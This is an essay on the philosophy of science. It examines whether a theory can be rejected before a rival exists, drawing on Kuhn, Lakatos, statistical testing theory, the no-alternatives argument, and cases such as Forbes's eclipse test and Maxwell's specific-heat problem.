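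Kuhn may instead have taken rejecting a theory to mean no longer using it. It would then make sense to demand proof that a theory is false before giving it up while it still works. Kline replied that people could go on using a theory even after it was proved false, because someone can know that a theory is false and also know that it solves certain problems. Besides classical mechanics, he mentions the conservation of parity, the principle that the laws of nature are the same for a process and its mirror image. Physicists learned in 1957 that some radioactive decays violate this principle, but they still use it where it holds.

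This shows that Kuhn's argument from Duhem does not establish the replacement thesis, though the thesis may still be true. Kline needs actual cases to refute the descriptive reading, and he offered two from physics, involving Newton and Maxwell. His argument is stronger against the normative reading. A rule requiring scientists to keep holding a theory needs a justification, and being unable to be certain that the theory is false does not provide one.

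Kline explicitly argued against the claim that scientists must accept an alternative before rejecting a theory. His reasoning applies equally to the weaker claim that an alternative must be available. If comparing a theory with nature can be enough to reject it, it doesn't matter whether scientists accept a rival or whether one exists.

### Admitting ignorance

The normative reading would forbid scientists to settle for what Musgrave and Pigden, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, call "undeluded ignorance", even if their only theory showed every sign of being false. Musgrave and Pigden do not argue against this rule at length, but a longer argument is easy to give. Scientists can stop believing a theory without having a rival to believe instead. They can suspend judgement, or they can disbelieve the theory without knowing what is true, much as a jury can reject the prosecution's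 story without naming another culprit.

Popper's view of acceptance, as John Watkins interpreted it, similarly allows scientists to reject their only theory and continue to work on it. Sepetyi (2025), in *Popper's and Lakatos's philosophies of science*, reports Watkins's complaint that Lakatos had misread Popper by taking rejecting a theory to mean ceasing to work on it. According to Watkins, Popper took accepting a theory to mean judging that it meets certain requirements and is the best of the available alternatives. A theory can fail to meet those requirements even if it has no competitors.

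People who would rather have no theory than a false or failing one must be able to recognise falsehood or failure without a rival to compare it with. Lakatos did something close to this when he criticised Rudolf Carnap, a philosopher who tried to build a logic of confirmation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how Carnap began by asking how facts can partly confirm a scientific theory. Each attempt at an answer raised further problems, and he ended up writing technical papers about drawing coloured balls from an urn. Lakatos counted this as degeneration because the programme had drifted away from its original question without finding anything more interesting. He did have a rival in mind, since he was defending Popper against Carnap, but a reader can compare Carnap's later papers with his original question without knowing anything about Popper.

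The argument for preferring ignorance is much less persuasive when a theory is mostly successful. An astronomer in 1890 convinced that Mercury's orbit refuted Newton would not have been ignorant about the planets. Newton's theory gave their positions very accurately, so the astronomer could deny that it was exactly true and still believe it was nearly right about them. Someone who gives up a programme with as poor a record as Lakatos attributed to Marxism can keep much less of it.

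The argument also applies only to belief. Someone who has to publish a calendar for next year can't suspend judgement about when Easter falls.

### Rejecting first and searching afterwards

Another objection to Kuhn concerns the example he discussed most, the Copernican revolution. It rests on a division of scientific discoveries into spontaneous, implicit and directed ones, with Kuhn right about the first two kinds but wrong about the third. Judging by the labels, a spontaneous discovery is one that nobody was looking for, an implicit one is already contained in work that people are doing for other reasons, and a directed one is made by somebody who sets out to find a new framework. Kuhn could be right about the first two because scientists may have the new idea before they think of giving up the old one. But somebody who sets out to find a new framework must already have decided that the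 old one will not do, since otherwise it would make more sense to look for a repair.

By his own account, Copernicus turned against the existing astronomy before he had anything to replace it with. In the preface to *On the Revolutions* (1543), he complains that astronomers disagree with one another and that some violate the principle that heavenly bodies move uniformly. He then says that he reread the philosophers to see whether anyone had proposed different motions, and found ancient authors who thought that the Earth moves. This account may not be accurate, because he wrote it long afterwards and for readers he was trying to win over.

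According to the same objection, scientists who reject a framework in this way are arguing by *reductio ad absurdum*, not by *modus tollens* as philosophers usually suppose. In modus tollens, one concludes that a theory is false because astronomers do not observe something they would observe if it were true. Duhem's point applies directly to such an argument. In a reductio, one assumes that the theory is true and derives a contradiction or an absurdity from it.

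Ptolemy's astronomy illustrates the difference. One of its principles was that heavenly motions are uniform and circular. To match the observed positions of the planets, Ptolemy had them move at a uniform rate as seen from a point away from the centre of their circles. A planet then speeds up and slows down as it travels round its circle, which violates the principle. An astronomer cannot remove this conflict by supposing an unseen planet or a faulty instrument, as Newtonians could with an anomaly, because it is within the system itself.

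Duhem's problem partly remains, because a contradiction shows that at least one assumption is false but not which one. Copernicus kept uniform circular motion, which Kepler later gave up. Still, if all the conflicting assumptions belong to the framework, the framework cannot be right as it stands, whichever of them is false. A reductio can therefore justify rejecting a framework in its existing form before anyone knows what will replace it. It does not rule out a revised version, and a defender of Lakatos would say that scientists should be looking only for a revised version at that stage.

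The Copernican case is a weaker counterexample to Kuhn's historical claim than it first appears. The replacement thesis is about communities, and most astronomers kept using Ptolemy's system for decades after 1543. Copernicus also mentions astronomers who used only spheres centred on the Earth, without Ptolemy's other devices. This was a different approach to the same problem, and people could work on it at the time, so the field had a rival in the loose sense of the word. The case does show that a scientist can reject a framework before looking for a replacement.

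*How Science Changes*, a website that collects discoveries of this kind, describes William Harvey's discovery of the circulation of the blood in much the same way. Earlier researchers knew that the valves in the veins let blood through in only one direction, and that this contradicted the accepted theory. According to *How Science Changes*, only Harvey was willing to act on the contradiction. He rejected the explanations of Galen, the ancient authority on medicine, and of his teacher Fabricius, and then looked for a better one.

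Alan Musgrave and William Berkson give some indirect support to the idea that doubt comes first. Sepetyi reports that both objected to Lakatos's claim that followers of a programme treat its hard core as irrefutable. Musgrave pointed out that Newtonians as eminent as Euler, Lagrange, Airy and Bessel had considered changing the law of gravity. Berkson thought every scientist had his own hard core, sometimes more than one, and could change his mind about what belonged in it.

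Neither objection refutes the replacement thesis, since a Newtonian who tries out a different law of gravity is proposing an alternative. Sepetyi agrees with both critics but still thinks it plausible that falsification depends on a better theory. He adds, however, that if all scientists had protected Newton's core as Lakatos described, nobody could have left the programme to found another, as Einstein did. Somebody has to question a framework before its rival exists. But a physicist can question the established theory and explore an alternative while still thinking the established theory is probably true, and so without rejecting it.

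### Whether the counterexamples concern only hypotheses

Defenders of Kuhn can reply that the clear cases of rejection without a replacement involve hypotheses, not frameworks. Kline accepts that many of them do. One of his examples is Ignaz Semmelweis, a physician in a Vienna maternity hospital in the 1840s, who rejected one explanation of childbed fever after another, none of them a paradigm, before he found the right one. He ruled out overcrowding, for instance, because the more crowded of the hospital's two divisions had fewer deaths.

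The reply works for the descriptive reading, because a claim about frameworks is compatible with any number of discarded hypotheses. But Kline pointed out that Kuhn meant the thesis as a criticism of the positivists, earlier philosophers who wrote about testing theories and had no notion of a paradigm. If the thesis is false of hypotheses and its defenders also withdraw it for theories, it no longer contradicts anything the positivists said.

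The reply does not support the normative reading, because Duhem's point applies to hypotheses as well. When Forbes tested the absorption account during the eclipse, he had to assume that the Sun's atmosphere was roughly spherical and that his instrument would show any difference in the lines. Brewster could have blamed either assumption, but he accepted the result. If scientists may reasonably reject a hypothesis in these circumstances without a replacement, Duhem's point cannot explain why they may not reject a theory without one. A defender needs another difference between hypotheses and theories. The obvious one is that much more depends on a theory, but this is only a good reason to require stronger evidence before rejecting it, and stronger evidence need not include a rival.

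Deborah Mayo's account of ordinary research makes it still harder to separate hypotheses from frameworks. Mayo (1996), a philosopher of statistics, describes what Kuhn called normal science as a series of severe and reliable tests of low-level experimental hypotheses. A severe test is, roughly, one that a hypothesis would very probably fail if it were false. Many of the auxiliary assumptions that scientists might blame for a failed prediction are low-level hypotheses of this kind. If scientists can test them one by one and most pass, they have fewer ways to protect the theory. Mayo thinks her account counts against Kuhn's view of revolutions.

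### Whether people who reject a theory still depend on it

People have long been able to use Ptolemy's devices without a settled view of what they are. This counts against a second reply, that someone who says they have rejected Ptolemy has not really done so, because they will still use his system to work out where Mars will be next month. According to *Historical Consolation for the Relativist*, the fifth-century philosopher Proclus saw difficulties both in taking the devices as real and in treating them as mere aids to calculation.

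If scientists have not rejected a theory until they stop using it, as this reply claims, then they have never rejected Newton's, and Kuhn loses one of his main examples of a revolution. A defender who wants to keep that example has to agree with Kline that people can reject a theory and still use it.

The reply does support the narrower rule that people who need predictions should not throw away their only means of making them, however little they believe in it. Even then, a replacement only has to give usable answers, so a table based on past observations might do instead of another framework. People can also follow this rule while openly declaring the theory false.

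### Whether a bare denial leaves anyone with work to do

Kuhn claimed that to reject a paradigm without a substitute is to reject science. An astronomer who knows only that Ptolemy was wrong doesn't know what to calculate or observe tomorrow. This is a serious concern for anyone deciding what to work on, but it is no reason to believe Ptolemy, because a person can be sure that a theory is wrong without having a better one.

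A specific denial also leaves researchers more to work on than a vague one. If a reductio shows which of a framework's assumptions conflict, researchers know that at least one of them has to go, and they can begin by trying to do without each in turn. Harvey's rejection of the accepted explanation of the valves left him with a definite question about what they were for. Kuhn himself wrote in *The Response to Crisis* that creative scientists must sometimes be able "to live in a world out of joint". If they can do that while a paradigm is failing, they can presumably do it for a while after they stop believing in it.

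On the constitutive reading, Kuhn's claim is true by definition. This implies that if Copernicus rejected Ptolemy's astronomy before he had his own, he was not doing science while he searched for it. A defender could reply that he had not truly rejected the old astronomy until he had finished the new one, but the only reason to say so is to save the definition. Kline dismissed definitions of this kind as useless. Sepetyi reports that Watkins noticed a similar circularity in Lakatos, where the hard core is whatever a programme's adherents hold irrefutable, and an adherent is anyone who holds the hard core irrefutable.

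Some of Kuhn's defenders would say that his critics have misunderstood what kind of claim he made. Kindi (2015), in *The Role of Evidence in Judging Kuhn's Model*, argues that Kuhn did not offer an empirical hypothesis that needs empirical support. If so, historical counterexamples are irrelevant. This reading is hard to reconcile with Kuhn's own statement that his generalisation about rejection was in part "simply a statement of historical fact", since at least that part could turn out to be false.

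## Whether evidence can count decisively against a theory that has no competitor

Kline argued that scientists can have enough evidence to reject a theory even if they have no other theory to adopt, but he did not say how to measure whether the evidence is enough. Statisticians have argued about a more exact version of this problem since the 1920s. They disagree about whether data can count against a hypothesis directly, or only by fitting another hypothesis better.

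### Tests with and without an alternative

The British statistician Ronald Fisher tested hypotheses without naming alternatives. Suppose someone tosses a coin ten times and gets nine heads. A fair coin gives nine or more heads about 1% of the time (11 of the 1,024 possible sequences). Fisher would conclude that either something rare had happened or the coin was not fair, and he would not need a theory of what was wrong with it. Inman's *Karl Pearson and R. A. Fisher on Statistical Tests* recounts how a letter to *Nature* attacked the logic of such tests in 1935. Fisher replied that a test can reject a hypothesis that the data contradict but can never establish that a hypothesis is true.

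But improbability alone is not enough reason to reject the hypothesis. If the coin is fair, every particular sequence of ten tosses has a probability of 1 in 1,024, including those that look ordinary. The tester has to choose some feature of the data, such as the number of heads, and ask how often a fair coin would produce a value at least that extreme. A sequence that alternates strictly between heads and tails has exactly five heads, so a test that counts heads would not reject the hypothesis. A test that counts changes between heads and tails would reject it, because a fair coin has only a 1 in 512 chance of alternating throughout ten tosses.

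Someone who decides to count changes presumably suspects that each toss affects the next, so Fisher may have relied on alternatives without stating them. Senn (2015) defends him in *Fisher's Alternative to the Alternative*, arguing that scientists learn from experience which tests work. In Senn's view, they want to know which tests are good in practice, not which would be good if some belief about the world were true. One reader replied that both schools then want the most sensitive test and differ only in how they find it. Even if that is right, a suspicion that the tosses affect one another is much less than a rival theory, because it identifies a way for the hypothesis to fail without explaining why it fails.

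Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, by contrast, required the tester to state the alternatives. In *On the Use and Interpretation of Certain Test Criteria* (1928), they proposed a criterion based on likelihood, the probability of the observed data if a given hypothesis is true. Mayo (1992) illustrates their mature method with a coin. The hypothesis is that heads has a probability of 0.5, and the alternatives are all the higher values. The tester decides in advance which outcomes lead to accepting the hypothesis and which lead to rejecting it.

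To work out how often a test will fail to reject a false hypothesis, the tester must specify what might be true instead. Suppose the tester rejects the hypothesis that a coin is fair when it lands heads at least nine times in ten tosses. The test will detect a coin that lands heads 90% of the time in about 74% of ten-toss trials, but one that lands heads 60% of the time in only about 5%. Pearson, quoted in *Performance or Probativeness?* (2015), wanted testers to rank the possible results so that each step made them more inclined to reject the hypothesis "in favour of alternatives which differ from it by increasing amounts".

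These alternatives are not rivals in Kuhn and Lakatos's sense. Someone who rejects 0.5 in favour of "some higher value" has learned that the coin is biased but cannot explain why. Neyman and Pearson's requirement therefore gives the replacement thesis little support. Their coin test also assumes that the tosses are independent. If they are not, the hypothesis and all its stated alternatives are wrong, and the test will not reveal this.

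Likelihoodists, who hold that evidence can only favour one hypothesis over another, come much closer to Lakatos. Hacking (1965), in *Logic of Statistical Inference*, wrote that we should reject a hypothesis if and only if some rival is much better supported. He measured support by the ratio of the two likelihoods but did not specify how large the ratio has to be. The statistician Richard Royall and the philosopher Elliott Sober later defended similar comparative views. Sober argued that modus tollens has no probabilistic version. One cannot infer that a hypothesis is probably false because it made an observed event very improbable, since every other hypothesis may have made that event even more improbable.

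Under this rule, rivals are too easy to invent. After any ten tosses, the hypothesis that the coin was bound to land exactly as it did gives the observed sequence a probability of 1, which is 1,024 times its probability for a fair coin. If that hypothesis counts as a rival, one can always reject the hypothesis that the coin is fair. Hacking avoided this by assuming that the true distribution belongs to a stated class and comparing only members of that class. Such a class is easy to state for a coin, but nobody has a list of all the possible theories of gravity, so a likelihoodist who wants to judge Newton's theory must first decide which rivals to take seriously.

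### The probability of a result if the theory is false

Bayesians assign probabilities to hypotheses and revise them as evidence comes in. Frequentists, as Sprenger explains, ask instead whether a procedure rarely leads to wrong conclusions in the long run. For a theory H and a result E, Bayes's theorem gives

P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / [P(H) × P(E | H) + P(not H) × P(E | not H)]

where P(E | H) is the probability of the result if the theory is true, and P(E | not H) is its probability if the theory is false.

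Suppose scientists are 90% confident in H, and then get a result that H gave only one chance in a thousand. If the result had a probability of 0.0001 given that H is false, their confidence in H rises to about 99%. If it had a probability of 0.01, their confidence falls to about 47%, and if it had a probability of 0.5, to about 2%. Only the probability of the result given that H is false differs between these cases, yet in the first case the surprising result makes the scientists more confident in H. The likelihoodists are therefore right that the probability of a result under H is not enough to determine whether the result counts against H. The only exception is a result that H rules out completely, which would reduce H's probability to zero whatever the alternatives.

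"Not H" covers every other way the world might be, including ways that nobody has thought of. P(E | not H) is an average over all of them, weighted by plausibility. If no one has formulated an alternative, no one can calculate this average.

A rough lower bound may be enough, though. H falls below 50% as long as the result had a probability of more than 0.009 given that H is false. If the scientists can defend a value of at least 0.1 for that probability, H falls to 8% or less, and they don't need a more exact value. They also don't have to consider every alternative. Suppose they judge that at least a fifth of the probability of "not H" belongs to possibilities that would give the result a probability of at least 0.5. The result's average probability across all the alternatives is then at least 0.1, even if the others rule it out.

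Scientists can sometimes defend an estimate of how probable the evidence would be if a theory were false, even without a rival theory. Suppose a theory implies that two quantities are unconnected. If it is false, they are connected somehow, and many kinds of connection would produce a visible correlation, so a strong correlation is fairly likely. The probability of an exact figure is harder to estimate. Nobody in 1890 could have said how probable the exact discrepancy in Mercury's orbit was if Newton's theory was wrong in some unknown way. An astronomer could more plausibly have estimated the chance of some detectable discrepancy, provided that they used the same loose description when estimating its probability under Newton's theory.

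Evidence can count decisively against a theory that has no competitor if there is good reason to think the result would not be very rare if the theory were false. If no one can defend even a rough lower bound on that probability, the same result may leave a careful person 99% or 2% confident in the theory. Calculating these figures also requires scientists to work out P(E | H), which raises Duhem's problem again because that probability depends on auxiliary assumptions as well as the theory.

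### Checking a model without a replacement

The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Cosma Shalizi think people should not use Bayes's theorem to judge whole models. In *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (2010), they point out that a Bayesian has to begin with a list of models and spread all the probability over it. Adding "none of the above" to the list would generally change the other probabilities substantially, even if someone could calculate how probable the data are under that option.

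If the true model is not on the list, more data do not expose the problem. Gelman and Shalizi give an approximate formula for the probability of a model θ after n observations:

p(θ | data) ≈ p(θ) × exp{−n(d(θ) − d*)}

Here d(θ) measures how far the predictions of model θ diverge from the real process, per observation, and d* is the smallest divergence of any model on the list. Only the difference between the two matters, so as n grows, the probability concentrates on the models with the smallest divergence, even if they are badly wrong. If the list contains only one model, a Bayesian remains certain of it whatever the data.

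Their remedy is to check the fitted model directly. The statistician uses it to simulate new data sets of the same size as the real one, then looks for features of the real data that the simulations hardly ever reproduce. Gelman used this kind of comparison in a study of how redrawing electoral districts affects the bias between parties in American states. The usual model assumed that redrawing shifts this bias by a fixed amount, whatever it was before. A graph showed that past bias predicted later bias much more closely in states that had not redrawn their districts. The researchers saw from this that the model was wrong before they had specified another. They then fitted one in which the effect depended on earlier bias, and found that redistricting mainly reduced bias instead of favouring one party.

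This is a clear case of rejecting a model before replacing it, but the replacement was a small modification that came soon. Gelman and Shalizi concede that Kuhn would have regarded most model checking as puzzle-solving within a paradigm. To show that the point also holds for large theories, they say that by the beginning of the twentieth century physicists could see that something in Newtonian physics would have to change, before relativity or quantum mechanics existed. They add that physicists today agree that general relativity and the standard model of particle physics are both ultimately wrong, partly because the two are incompatible, although no one has a replacement. Kuhn could accept much of this, since he allowed for disbelief during a crisis. But it is evidence against the view that physicists need a rival to *know* that a theory is false.

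Gelman and Shalizi quote the Bayesian statistician Mark Schervish, who answered that tests without alternatives "have no role to play in the Bayesian framework". On his view, anyone willing to consider a model outside the list of candidates should add it and calculate again. Gelman and Shalizi reply that no list could contain every model that might be correct. Their reply seems right for social science, and it is at least as strong for theories that nobody has yet imagined. Schervish's advice is useful only to someone who already has another model to add.

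Checks of this kind can also make rejection too easy. Gelman and Shalizi themselves hold that every model in social science is false and that anyone with enough data can show it. They therefore want to know how a model fails and whether the failure undermines the conclusions people draw from it. They also warn that a significance test can greatly overstate the evidence against a hypothesis. If a measurement with normally distributed error just reaches the usual 5% threshold, it is only about seven times as probable under even the best-fitting alternative value as under the hypothesis. Someone who began at even odds should therefore still give the hypothesis a probability of about 13%. A community that dropped a framework over one such result would act rashly, whether or not the framework had a rival.

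### Severe tests and Laudan's objection

Laudan eventually used a problem with Mayo's account of severe tests to support his view that scientists must always compare theories with their competitors. To know that a test is severe, one must know how likely the theory would be to pass it if the theory were false. Following the philosopher John Earman, Laudan (1997) objected in *How about Bust?* that this requires averaging over unknown rivals, which is impossible and is the same problem that Bayesians face.

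Mayo's answer was to test smaller claims. She granted that the eclipse observations could not severely test general relativity as a whole, because other theories of space and time also predict that the Sun bends light by more than Newton's theory allows. The observations did severely test the claim that light bends by about the amount Einstein predicted. She thought scientists could build up to severe tests of larger theories this way. Laudan called this changing the subject. If indefinitely many general theories fit all the small claims that have passed, those claims together will never single out one general theory.

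He proposed that scientists should judge theories only against their known rivals. On this view, accepting a theory means holding that it is more reliable than its known rivals, and rejecting it means holding that it is worse than at least one of them. A test is severe if the theory has survived it and its known rivals have not. Scientists then don't need to consider theories that do not yet exist.

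Laudan's definition of rejection works well when a theory has rivals, but it gives no useful verdict when there are none. A theory without known rivals cannot be worse than any of them, so in Laudan's sense nobody can reject it, however badly it does. He seems to have recognised that this account was incomplete. In his scheme for dealing with a failed prediction, scientists try replacing the auxiliary assumption, then the theory, then both. If they cannot find any combination that works, they should suspend belief in both. They then stop believing the theory without having rejected it by his definition. Laudan's account therefore supports the replacement thesis only in its use of the word "rejection", and gives defenders of the thesis no reason to go on believing such a theory.

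His objection also applies much more strongly to accepting a theory that has no rival than to rejecting it. Crediting a theory with passing a test requires knowing how often it would pass if it were false. A tester who rejects it for failing mainly needs to know how often it would fail if it were true, which can be worked out from the theory and its auxiliary assumptions. The Bayesian example shows that knowing this is not quite enough, since the failure might be even less likely if the theory were false. But a tester who chooses a sensible measure of misfit usually has reason to expect larger values when the theory is false, even without knowing how much larger.

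### The no-alternatives argument

Scientists sometimes treat the lack of a rival as evidence that a theory is right. If many able people have looked for an alternative for a long time and found none, perhaps there are few to find. In *The No Alternatives Argument* (2014), Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger showed that this reasoning can be sound. If it applies to a failing theory, it gives defenders of the replacement thesis a reason unrelated to Duhem for keeping the theory.

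Their conclusion is about whether a theory is empirically adequate, which means consistent with all past and future observations. They do not argue that it is true, because anyone can make up endless theories that differ from it in nothing observable. They count theories with the same predictions as one theory, and usually ignore differences in a single parameter. An alternative must also satisfy certain theoretical constraints, fit the existing data and make distinct predictions for some future experiments. They then prove that failing to find one raises the probability that the theory is adequate, under five conditions:

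1. For anyone who already knew the number of alternatives, the failed search would say nothing more about the theory.
2. The number of alternatives is independent of the difficulty of the problem, which includes the limits of the scientists' abilities and tools.
3. More alternatives never make a failed search more likely, and greater difficulty never makes it less likely.
4. More alternatives never make the theory more likely to be adequate.
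5. For at least one pair of numbers that might be the true one, the smaller number makes both a failed search and the theory's adequacy strictly more likely.

The result holds even for someone who suspects there are infinitely many alternatives, provided they are not certain. Herzberg (2014), in *A note on "The no alternatives argument"*, later proved a version without the second condition.

An invented example shows how the argument works. Suppose there is a 0.3 chance that a theory has few alternatives and a 0.7 chance that it has many. The theory has a 0.8 chance of being adequate if there are few and a 0.1 chance if there are many, so its overall chance of being adequate is 0.31. A search for alternatives would find none with probability 0.9 if there are few, and 0.5 if there are many. After an unsuccessful search, the chance that there are few rises from 0.3 to about 0.44, and the chance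 that the theory is adequate rises from 0.31 to about 0.40.

How much the theory's probability rises depends on how good the search was. If a weak search would find nothing 85% of the time even when there were many alternatives, the probability rises only to about 0.32. If a thorough search would find nothing only 10% of the time in the same situation, it rises to about 0.66. In a post for their publisher's blog, Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger accept that the increase may be negligible. An unsuccessful search also makes it more likely that the problem is too hard for present-day science, and they admit that the failed search may support this explanation more than it supports the theory.

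Van Basshuysen (2015), in *Dawid et al.’s [2015] No Alternatives Argument*, objects that the proof begs the question. Scientists do not draw theories at random like lottery tickets, so he sees no reason why the number of unknown alternatives should affect the probability of the theory they have. He also gives a counterexample to the fourth condition, in which ten theories are equally likely and five of them imply some background claim. Evidence then eliminates one of those five, which makes the claim less likely. He argues that the four remaining theories that imply the claim should fall slightly below their original 10%, although they have fewer rivals.

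The counterexample does not work, because it counts the same evidence twice. The background claim becomes less likely only because one of the theories that imply it has been eliminated. Once the probability of each of the nine remaining theories has risen to one in nine, no further adjustment is needed. His more general complaint is better, because the theorem's fifth condition assumes that the number of alternatives matters, so the theorem will not persuade anyone who denies this.

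Much of the interest in the argument comes from string theory, which aims to describe gravity and quantum phenomena together and which physicists cannot test with present technology. In *String theory can survive even without empirical evidence*, Dawid argues that decades without a viable alternative, along with unexpected predictions, can make it probable that the theory is viable. He and his co-authors also suggested considering a field's record. If theories without known rivals have often succeeded in a field, the next one deserves more trust. From the 1980s, for example, particle physicists were confident in the Higgs mechanism, which explains how particles have mass, partly because they knew of no other account that fitted the data. In 2012 experimenters found the particle it predicts. But string theorists can claim that their theory has no rivals only if they set strict requirements,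 since other physicists work on different approaches to quantum gravity.

None of this helps a theory much if it has already failed badly. If the theory really conflicts with past observations, it is not empirically adequate, and no search for alternatives can change that. There may still be some doubt about the conflict, as in the Bayesian example, where the failed prediction divided H's odds by 500 and left its probability at about 1.8%. The ordinary search in the example above multiplies a theory's odds by about 1.5, which would raise H's probability only to about 2.7%.

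### Unconceived alternatives

In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), the philosopher Kyle Stanford used historical cases to argue that scientists are bad at thinking of alternatives to their theories. Charles Darwin, for example, supposed that parts of the body throw off tiny particles that collect in the reproductive organs and pass to the offspring. According to Stanford, Darwin never seriously considered that parents and children might resemble one another because both develop from the same inherited material. Evidence available at the time supported that idea as well. Stanford found the same pattern repeatedly, and concluded that today's fundamental theories probably also have serious competitors that nobody has thought of.

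Laudan had already answered a weaker argument in *Demystifying Underdetermination*. He accepted that indefinitely many theories can imply any finite body of evidence, but denied that this makes them all equally worthy of belief. Stanford can agree, because the missing alternatives he relies on are theories that later scientists took seriously and often adopted, rather than merely possible ones.

Anjan Chakravartty replied to Stanford in 2008 that unconceived alternatives need not worry someone who believes only the parts of a theory that are likely to survive in its successors. Michael Devitt replied in 2011 that scientific methods have improved, so the failures of earlier scientists are a poor guide to those of later ones. Chakravartty defends parts of current theories but concedes that the whole may be replaced. Devitt's reply is a better defence of the no-alternatives argument, though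 it needs evidence that scientists have become better at inventing theories, not just at testing them.

Stanford's cases suggest that a search will often find no alternatives even when they exist, as the weak search did in the two-state example. The Higgs case suggests that searches in some parts of physics are less likely to miss them. Both sides can be right about different fields, and a record of success in particle physics is weak evidence of how well people search for theories of heredity or of the mind.

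Stanford's argument also makes it easier to reject a theory that has no rival. Someone who says a theory must be right because nobody can think of an alternative is assuming that "not H" contains almost no serious theories. Stanford's cases give reason to think that it does contain some, even if no one can yet describe them. They do not show how probable a particular failed prediction would be on those theories, so the rough lower bound still needs its own defence.

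The lack of a rival is evidence for a theory only if people have looked for one and would probably have found one if it existed. How strong that evidence is depends on how many people searched, for how long, and whether similar searches had succeeded before. If nearly everyone in a field was trained in one framework and works on its problems, the framework may have no rival because nobody has tried to build one.

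## Theories in physics given up before a successor appeared

Kline thought that scientists had often rejected a theory without accepting another, but he described his historical examples only briefly. Two of them, the dark lines in sunlight and the specific heats of gases, look rather different in the original papers. Leading physicists also lost faith in two ambitious theories, the vortex theory of atoms and the quantum theory of the early 1920s, before they had others to replace them.

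### The dark lines in sunlight

When a prism spreads sunlight into a spectrum, thin dark lines appear where light is missing. William Wollaston reported them in 1802, and Joseph Fraunhofer later mapped 354 of them. Brewster found similar lines when he passed lamplight through what was then called nitrous acid gas. He therefore suspected that gases in the Sun's atmosphere absorb the missing light.

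In *Note Relative to the Supposed Origin of the Deficient Rays* (1836), Forbes first considered other causes of the lines. The prism could not be responsible, because the lines hardly vary with its material. The Earth's atmosphere could not produce most of them either, because starlight would then show the same lines as sunlight. To test Brewster's view that the Sun's atmosphere produced them, Forbes used an annular eclipse at Edinburgh, in which the Moon covered the middle of the Sun and left a bright ring. If Brewster was right, light from this ring should have shown more and broader lines than ordinary sunlight.

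Forbes passed sunlight through a slit about a fiftieth of an inch wide to a prism and a small telescope thirty feet away. He had studied the spectrum the day before to fix it in his memory. During the eclipse he concentrated on three groups of lines, in the red, the green and the indigo, and saw no change in their number, position or thickness. He concluded that this "proves decisively" that the Sun's atmosphere had nothing to do with the lines. He saw no need to repeat the experiment and had no plans to continue with the subject.

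Kline says that Brewster and the rest of the scientific community agreed. The German naturalist Alexander von Humboldt did cite Forbes's result against Brewster in *Cosmos*, but wrote only that Brewster was "probably" wrong. Brewster himself had not ruled out his old account by January 1860, when he and the chemist John Gladstone submitted *On the Lines of the Solar Spectrum*. The paper lists three possible explanations: the light is already incomplete when it leaves the Sun's bright surface, the Sun's atmosphere absorbs part of it, or the Earth's atmosphere does. Brewster and Gladstone had each compared the Sun's edge with its centre and found no difference, but they still called the origin of the lines "an undecided question". Gladstone learned of Forbes's experiment only after they had submitted the paper, even though Forbes had tested Brewster's own account.

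Forbes clearly rejected the absorption account, but Brewster in 1860 was closer to suspending judgement. The account also had rivals. Forbes suggested that sunlight might be incomplete from the start, which Brewster and Gladstone took to be Fraunhofer's view, though they doubted that anyone could prove it. The idea that the Earth's atmosphere caused the lines was easier to investigate. If it did, lamplight should acquire the lines as it passes through the air, so in 1859 Gladstone examined the light of the Beachy Head lighthouse from as far as twenty-seven miles away. He saw no lines, but the light was too faint for him to trust the result much. These rivals were weak, and Kline can fairly say that nobody had a satisfactory explanation. But people could work on at least one of them, so the case counts more against the claim that scientists must *accept* an alternative before giving up a theory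 than against the claim that one must be *available*.

In 1859 Kirchhoff returned to absorption and showed that a vapour absorbs the same colours that it emits when it glows, which connected particular dark lines with particular elements. Forbes's observations were correct, but he drew the wrong conclusion because he assumed that all the light starts from the same depth and that light from the edge then crosses much more absorbing gas. The Sun has no sharp surface beneath a separate absorbing layer. Light from the edge comes, on average, from higher up, so the lines change much less than he expected.

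Brewster and Gladstone noticed that one of the dark bands produced by nitrous acid gas looks much the same whether the layer of gas is thin or thick. They used this to defend the idea that the Earth's atmosphere causes the lines. It could also have helped rescue the idea that the Sun's atmosphere causes them, because it showed that a longer path through that atmosphere need not make every line visibly broader.

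Forbes therefore faced Duhem's problem in practice, and he blamed the wrong assumption. If he had insisted on a better theory before rejecting Brewster's, he would have kept an idea that was largely right. This supports Lakatos's caution somewhat, but a single case does not justify a rule. Under the same policy, Semmelweis would have kept blaming childbed fever on overcrowding until he found its real cause.

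### Maxwell and the specific heats of gases

Kline's example from the work of James Clerk Maxwell concerns a much larger theory, the kinetic theory of gases. It holds that a gas consists of molecules in rapid motion, and that their impacts on the walls of the container produce its pressure. The theory also predicts how much heat is needed to warm a gas by one degree. A gas in a sealed rigid container needs less heat than one that expands at constant pressure, because the expanding gas also does work by pushing back its surroundings. The ratio of these two amounts is called the ratio of the specific heats.

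Maxwell's version of the theory implied that collisions share energy equally, on average, among all the independent ways in which a molecule can move. Suppose that there are *f* of these. In modern notation, each contributes RT/2 to the energy of one mole of gas, where T is the absolute temperature and R is a constant. Leaving aside energy stored in stretched bonds, the calculation is:

energy = (f/2)RT

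specific heat at constant volume = (f/2)R

specific heat at constant pressure = (f/2)R + R

ratio = (f + 2)/f

The additional R is the work that one mole of gas does as it expands when warmed by one degree at constant pressure. A point-like molecule can move in three directions, so f is 3 and the ratio is 5/3, or about 1.67. A molecule with an irregular shape can also rotate about three axes, so f is 6 and the ratio is 8/6, or about 1.33. The measured ratio for common gases such as hydrogen and oxygen is 1.40 or 1.41.

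A ratio of 1.41 would require f to be about 4.9. A more complicated molecule makes the disagreement worse, because each new kind of internal motion increases f and lowers the ratio. If f is 8, for example, the ratio is 1.25. This helps explain why, as Kline reports, Maxwell considered increasingly complex molecules and concluded that no internal mechanism would work.

*New Foundations Laid by Maxwell and Boltzmann* recounts how Maxwell concluded in 1860 that a gas made of the particles his theory assumed could not have the ratio of specific heats that experimenters had measured. According to Kline, Maxwell decided that the kinetic theory was wrong and beyond repair, but had no idea what would prove correct. If so, he rejected a theory, much of which he had invented, before a successor existed.

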